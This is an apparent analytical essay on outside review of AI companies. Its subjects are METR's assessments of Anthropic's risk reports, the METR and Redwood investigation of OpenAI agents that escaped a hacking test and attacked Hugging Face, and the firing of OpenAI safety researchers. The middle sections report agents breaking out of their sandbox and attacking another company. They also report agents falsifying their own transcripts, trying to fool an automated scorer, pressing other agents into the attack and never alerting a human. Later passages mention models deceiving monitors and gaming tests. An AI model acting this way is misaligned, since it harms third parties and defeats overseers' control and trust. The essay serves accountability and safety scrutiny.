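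Readers now had to ask how much faster the model made the company's research, rather than whether it could replace a junior researcher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to another commentary, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

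Anthropic had also rewritten two of its thresholds, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold for new kinds of weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. TÜV SÜD also changed the standard for passing when it certified the Brumadinho dam. Anthropic at least made its changes publicly, and a developer may have good reasons to make a vague threshold more precise. But an outside reviewer who checks only whether a model is below the threshold will not notice that the company has changed it.

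Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, can require an outside review of a risk report even if Anthropic's managers would rather avoid one. The Next Web and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, both noted that the Trust had not done so by August. METR's reviews took place because the company wanted them.

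Reviews by invitation can leave gaps. SecureBio has published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, based on private data and answers to follow-up questions. But for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of whether the model could help a well-resourced team develop a new chemical or biological weapon, although it gave outsiders an almost final version to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. Anthropic's own judgement of the weapons risk depended heavily on a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The Trust could use its power to fill such gaps.

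### METR's findings of November 2026

METR published reviews of two sections of the August report, the one on misalignment on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. For the second review, it compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May METR had accepted the conclusion despite doubting the evidence, but in November it disagreed with Anthropic's description of the situation itself.

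On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and training methods, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. They met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who METR thought knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

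METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was a combined score from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought most of the current acceleration probably came from using AI in research. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

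The research was speeding up mainly because AI was assisting people, and AI had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR had warned in May that Anthropic's survey could not rule out this kind of acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote that colleagues had done the study, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The numbers do not quite settle this. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. AI alone has then made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping researchers during part of METR's comparison period. If it had made them 10% faster then, progress is now 2.2 times its pace without AI, which is above the threshold. A company that writes its own threshold can choose between such readings, so it needs to specify one before it has the results.

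METR also cited employees' own estimates of their productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for computers to run the experiment, so this figure can be consistent with progress only doubling. But METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, and it was right to call these estimates hard to interpret and to base its main figure on test scores as well.

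The team did not fully agree on the estimate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreements, and METR attributed the estimate of a doubling to most of the project's staff, not all of them. METR staff had already disagreed publicly in July, when Thomas Kwa argued that AI had plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do and noted that others at METR disagreed. Knowing that a team disagreed only gives readers reason to be less certain, but a signed opinion like Kwa's also includes the dissenter's reasons.

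### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR had no right to object, but it could disclose that material had been redacted, say whether its findings depended on that material, and publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's control over METR's text had thus changed since the first review.

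| Review | What Anthropic could do to METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check it for confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | No redactions |
| November 2026 (study of acceleration) | Redact any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

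Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. He wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its progress and of where it stood under its policy.

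The roadmap argument is serious, because a rival could copy a method that METR had described in detail. It applies much less to readers who do not build AI models. Anthropic could show the full report to a government agency or to independent experts bound by confidentiality, and let them say whether it supports METR's conclusions. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the document. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so its commercial reasons for secrecy deserve some scrutiny.

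METR acknowledged that the redactions made the public rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the people who had seen it were unsure how to combine it. In the glyphosate case, several regulators could at least read the manufacturers' unpublished studies and disagree about them. Here, METR was the only outside organisation to publish a judgement based on the hidden evidence.

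Much of the news coverage included the caveats. KSL and NDTV both reported that the redactions had limited what METR could report. A German translation on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, kept METR's full statement about the redactions, but the editor's introduction mentions neither them nor the uncertainty. In it, the editor calls the argument sound, notes that the report uses the word "acceleration" 153 times, and lowers their own estimate of the doubling time for AI abilities from 3.1 months to 3.0.

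### METR's ties to the companies

METR takes no payment for its reviews, but it uses free computing from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donations fund its work, and donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore probably do without the free computing, but it could not replace the access to internal data that made the November study possible.

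METR has also disclosed that its ties to the companies include shared offices and personal relationships. A reviewer may find it harder to criticise a friend's work than a stranger's. Such ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and regular contact also helps a reviewer learn which questions to ask. The votes on the FDA's drug committees suggest that METR, which works with several competing developers, is in a better position than a reviewer who depends on Anthropic alone.

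METR does not seem to have shaped its published opinions to please Anthropic. It accepted the company's conclusion three times, but its objections grew more serious, and in November it contradicted Anthropic's account just before the planned share sale. Its opinions are easier to trust because its relationship with Anthropic continued, and in October some of its staff started working inside the company. The weakness is in the information METR receives. It could not directly verify some of the computing estimates Anthropic gave it for the first review, and it said afterwards that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

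## The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR's reviews for Anthropic dealt mostly with harm that AI might do, but in August 2026 it published an investigation of an actual incident. In July, hundreds of AI agents, copies of a model that work on their own, had escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

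OpenAI then invited three researchers to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI commissioned the review and controlled most of what the investigators could see and publish, although they called it independent.

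### Six days at OpenAI

Under an agreement reached on 29 July, the investigators had two days in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, the only place where they could study the agents' logs. OpenAI invited them back for four more days, on 5 and 6 August and 15 and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

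The three investigators could not have read the evidence themselves in six days. Much of it consisted of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages.

Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, though it ran only about 5% of the agents. Wijk found Sol's analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times story. In one case, Sol summarised an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of Sol review the case, and it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem because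 the other agents had approved the act.

Wijk and colleagues were not confident that they would have noticed if Sol had lied to them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of them half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". They defended their method by saying, correctly, that manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, but that time limit was one of OpenAI's terms.

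In late July, METR had proposed that outside experts investigating such incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it also prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances.

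### How OpenAI's selection of evidence affected the findings

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | Search for signs of steps in the intrusion | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | The same set | Roughly 30% |
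| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | Added those that mentioned the main message board | Just over 90% |

After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantially more time to assemble everything they had asked for.

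On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board to measure how much their transcripts left out. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, or 40%, but with so few messages the true share could have been anywhere from 16% to 68% (95% confidence interval). OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25%, which narrows the range to about 20% to 30%. Allowing for some missed matches, it put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI's staff had produced the best evidence that their own selection of transcripts was incomplete, and the company invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

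A commissioner's selection can distort a finding even if every document is genuine. Suppose 1,200 agents take part in an attack, and none of the 285 transcripts that the company hands over shows an agent falsifying its own record. If the company picked the 285 at random, the investigators can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the agents did so, because

(1 − 0.01)²⁸⁵ ≈ 0.06

If the company picked them in some other way, the sample sets no such limit, and all of the other 915 agents (76% of the total) could in principle have falsified their records.

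OpenAI's search picked out agents that had taken part in the intrusion, so it does not look like an attempt to flatter the company. But it could miss agents that had mainly organised others or worked on something else. After two visits, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others.

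On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests, and they may have missed them earlier because they lacked time as well as data. Still, if OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a report without one of its main findings.

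The investigators had no right to demand the fuller data, but they were allowed to describe the terms of their work. Their 7 August draft warned that they had probably seen only a minority of the activity. OpenAI could have let them publish that warning, but it supplied the rest of the data, probably partly to avoid it.

### What was out of scope

OpenAI set the investigation's formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account supports the second date. The dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude what the agents did to OpenAI.

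The two sides agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions about matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed in its July post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

| Out of scope | Where readers can find an account |
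|---|---|
| Message boards that agents had used in training since May | OpenAI's own report |
| The agents' attack on OpenAI's systems, which continued until 19 July | OpenAI's own report |
| How training had produced the behaviour | OpenAI's own report |
| The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and remedies | OpenAI's own report |
| How far the agents got into the systems they attacked | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's reports |
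| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Scattered reports of other incidents |
| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Neither of the two reports |

OpenAI's extra question was fair, and the answer was yes. The creators of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks used as the test, estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But because that question was included and the one about training was left out, the outside report could blame the test but could not examine how OpenAI had trained the model.

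Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, soon asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about another case, in which the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. When it redacted something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers something was missing. The investigators also addressed redactions that the text did not mention, stating on the first page that "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

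This safeguard is useful because readers know to be careful if the statement is missing or weaker, but it covers only redactions. OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to its feedback. Readers cannot see those changes. The tone of the Reactor Safety Study's summary misled readers more than any missing figure did.

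The most visible cut was to the excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 of them, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators kept the excerpts they thought most important and paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

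The agents wrote in a clipped private jargon, so paraphrasing them involved a lot of guesswork. The investigators warned that they might have misread one agent's plan entirely. In another case, they were so unsure what the agent had meant that they left out the paraphrase as well as the original words. With the original words, other researchers could have tried their own readings. A rival might learn something about how OpenAI trains its models from raw reasoning, but it is not obvious why 30 excerpts are safe to publish and 100 are not.

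The investigators wrote in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", an admission that is rare in commissioned reviews. They added that they still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

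Readers usually have to infer a conflict of interest from a reviewer's ties, but these reviewers said that theirs had affected the text. They did not say which passages, so outsiders cannot tell whether they softened an adjective or dropped a paragraph. The conflict may also have affected their praise of OpenAI, since praising a company for its openness is an obvious way to encourage it to invite them again.

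### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, at the same time as the investigators' report. OpenAI had been reading the investigators' drafts for more than three weeks and used their work in its own analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their scope. As a result, the two reports differ in places, and neither explains why.

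The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. By this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Sol classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. Both motives were clearly present, but OpenAI's version makes the attack look like ordinary cheating and leaves out most of the attempted cover-up.

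OpenAI and the investigators also seem to disagree about the agents' records. OpenAI accepted that agents had tried to tamper with them, but said no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

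The investigators' report is much better on the agents. It describes how some agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and how "recruiters" pressed agents with little chance of passing to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but a scan of the transcripts found that only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI's report contains almost none of the agents' own words. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report, though slightly shorter, includes code and evidence from its systems.

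Only the company's report describes what people at OpenAI knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the hacking test, which were again using a message board, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. When the agents' activity brought down an internal system in early July, the managers responsible for incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

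OpenAI also disclosed that its training had rewarded some cheating, and that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. It deserves credit for publishing these damaging admissions, but it chose what to disclose, and no outsider had checked the admissions. OpenAI wrote in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post it wrote "should have". It had also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company working with its lawyers, to validate key findings, but did not report what CrowdStrike had concluded.

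In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI had shown little self-reflection, especially about its decisions and safety culture, and found the outside report far more revealing. However, the outside investigators could not examine OpenAI's decisions.

### Criticism and defence

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed the lawsuit in the story. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research and Greenblatt's boss, also criticized the investigation. He said that it had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the attack on OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether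 OpenAI was fixing the problem.

One reader on an online forum went further, arguing that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI could redact it, end the investigators' free use of its models and leave them out next time. Another thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they saw how much of what happened fell outside the period they were investigating. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the investigators more time and data than it had promised.

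The investigators thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI also called it an important precedent and said it would use the lessons to support future investigations better. The praise is largely deserved on access, since few companies let outsiders read more than a thousand internal records within weeks of an embarrassing failure. It is less convincing on scope and editorial control, because a future commissioner could cite this case to justify the same limits.

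If the investigators had withdrawn in protest, the public would have had only OpenAI's report, which lacked the account of the agents' motives and the evidence of falsified transcripts. They were also free to express stronger opinions elsewhere. Cotra wrote in a personal newsletter that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which went well beyond the seven agreed questions.

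Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the intellectual property argument. Khlaaf told The New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

Air-accident investigation shows how this can work. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, take the flight recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses. It decides which questions to ask and usually takes a year or more to answer them. The board also depends on the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline for engineers who know the aircraft. These companies can propose findings, but the board writes the report and they cannot remove passages from it. The law protects trade secrets and cockpit recordings, but the board, not the airline, applies those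 rules. The law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence, so companies have one less reason to resist those conclusions.

| | Air-accident board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | By invitation, as Platformer stressed |
| Evidence | The board can demand it | OpenAI chose it, and added more on request |
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions |
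| Final text | The board decides | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| Next investigation | The law provides for it | OpenAI may or may not invite them |

An investigator with a legal right to return would not have to worry about being invited back. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. In the United States, Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that even reporting was still voluntary. After the breakouts at OpenAI, experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

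## Dissent by staff and advisers at AI companies

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 1 October 2026, five weeks after they published their report, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Outside reviewers depend on employees like these, who usually notice problems first and know which records to ask for.

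### The dismissals at OpenAI

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, gives the fullest account. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. In the summer of 2026, AI researchers were discussing new designs that would let a model think for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI gave permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, who received a version without company secrets.

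On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused", but the company opened an inquiry into the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used auto-deleting messages to chat with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

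OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details.

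Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave only one reason for the firing, which was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni was told the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI's stated reason for firing Wang was repeated access to an executive's email. Wang had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and says they opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

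The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since someone whose job is to talk to auditors can still break a rule on sensitive information by the way they do it, especially if the company has never spelled out the rule. Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI cannot show what was in them and the researchers cannot show that they were harmless. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but an employer has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders about unreleased models.

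OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner described the leak as a harmless brainstorming document shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which act led to the dismissal. The blogger accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to say little in public about former staff. But those reasons hardly prevent OpenAI from telling the three safety researchers themselves, in writing, what they did wrong.

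On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the rules it writes for its staff will be a better test.

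Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three people OpenAI dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

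Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni added that these colleagues worry the company will search their phones. Both are in dispute with OpenAI and are describing what unnamed people told them. But staff may well become more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because they don't know what those grounds were.

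Such caution can make an outside review much less reliable. Suppose one researcher in five at a company knows of a flaw in its tests, and an evaluator interviews nine, the number METR and Redwood spoke to in some depth at OpenAI. If everyone who knows about the flaw mentions it, the chance that the evaluator hears of it is

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%

If fear silences three-quarters of those who know, only one researcher in 20 will mention it, and the chance falls to

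1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

The evaluator cannot easily tell the difference, since people who keep quiet about one flaw may answer every other question helpfully.

### The case for confidentiality

A developer cannot let every employee decide what is secret, because its model designs may be worth billions to a rival and spying is a real concern. The Free Press Journal reported that a few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Outside evaluators also work with several competing developers, and their staff change jobs; METR has since hired Greenblatt.

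Secrecy can also serve safety. Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, and a leaked description of how to build one could help start that race. A researcher who wants models to keep writing down their reasoning therefore has their own reason not to reveal the design of a model that doesn't.

These are good arguments for having a rule, but staff also need to know what the rule is. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. That rule is clear enough to follow, but the exception for architectures covers the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak. An evaluator that learns nothing about a new architecture may not know that its usual way of monitoring a model is about to stop working.

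### Warnings that reached executives

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to run as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

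In its September story, the newspaper described this exchange as previously unreported, so OpenAI had apparently left it out of its own technical report on the attack, where it acknowledged several other missed signals. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI had also not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress. A spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI had internal channels for reporting safety issues. But these employees had already reached the people in charge, so a better channel would not have helped them.

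OpenAI does sometimes act on its researchers' concerns. On 28 September, three days before the dismissals, news broke that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking the user's permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain could point to worsening test results, but the two employees were warning that the tests themselves were unsafe, and had no such scores to show before something went wrong.

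### Doubts about unreleased models

In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Models that earn rewards for passing tests can learn to game them, and the most advanced ones had reportedly given deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* adds that staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

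Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow or hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. As reported, neither company disputed that employees have these doubts.

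Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common the doubts are at companies with thousands of employees. A firmer number is Wang's count of 1,386 signatures on the July letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI developers. But people could sign the letter without thinking any particular model was unsafe to release.

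Published assessments do not appear to record any employee's view that a model should be held back. An unreleased model has no system card, but a risk report can cover it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic used a risk report to disclose "Model 2", an unreleased model that its staff used heavily. The company said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so this was not a case of staff doubts stopping a launch.

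The closest thing to a published record of staff dissent at an AI company is probably the five employees' first survey answers in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, but those were about the model's abilities, not whether to release it. METR, by comparison, has acknowledged in print that its own staff disagreed.

Employees can resign and make their reasons public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in September and wrote that they were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The outside report on the Hugging Face attack had helped alarm Coxon. After the resignation, the heads of both companies endorsed a slower pace of development. Unlike most of the doubts reported in Axios, Coxon's warning was signed and gave an argument, but Anthropic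 lost an employee who might have objected again from inside.

### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council on well-being and AI, made up of outside experts it had chosen from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI wrote in its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A few hours after the council's introduction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman had not warned the staff and later suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue.

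OpenAI first promised this "adult mode" for December 2025 and then postponed it to early 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Versiunea „erotică” a ChatGPT a fost suspendată pe termen nedefinit la OpenAI*. In January the company told the council that it was going ahead despite the members' earlier reservations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story that relies on unnamed sources, describes the members as "unanimous—and furious". They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

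The warning about minors was easy to check against the error rate of OpenAI's age-estimation system, which had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, up to 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week could have gained access.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, saying it was giving priority to other products. It still intended to release the feature eventually. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the project indefinitely and wanted to wait for long-term research on the effects of explicit chats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

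OpenAI eventually did roughly what its advisers wanted, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision. It kept to its plan for weeks after they unanimously objected. By the time it shelved the project, employees and investors had also objected, the age checks had proved unreliable, and the press had reported the dispute. OpenAI mentioned only other products when it explained the March delay. Without the leaks, the public would not have known that the whole council was opposed.

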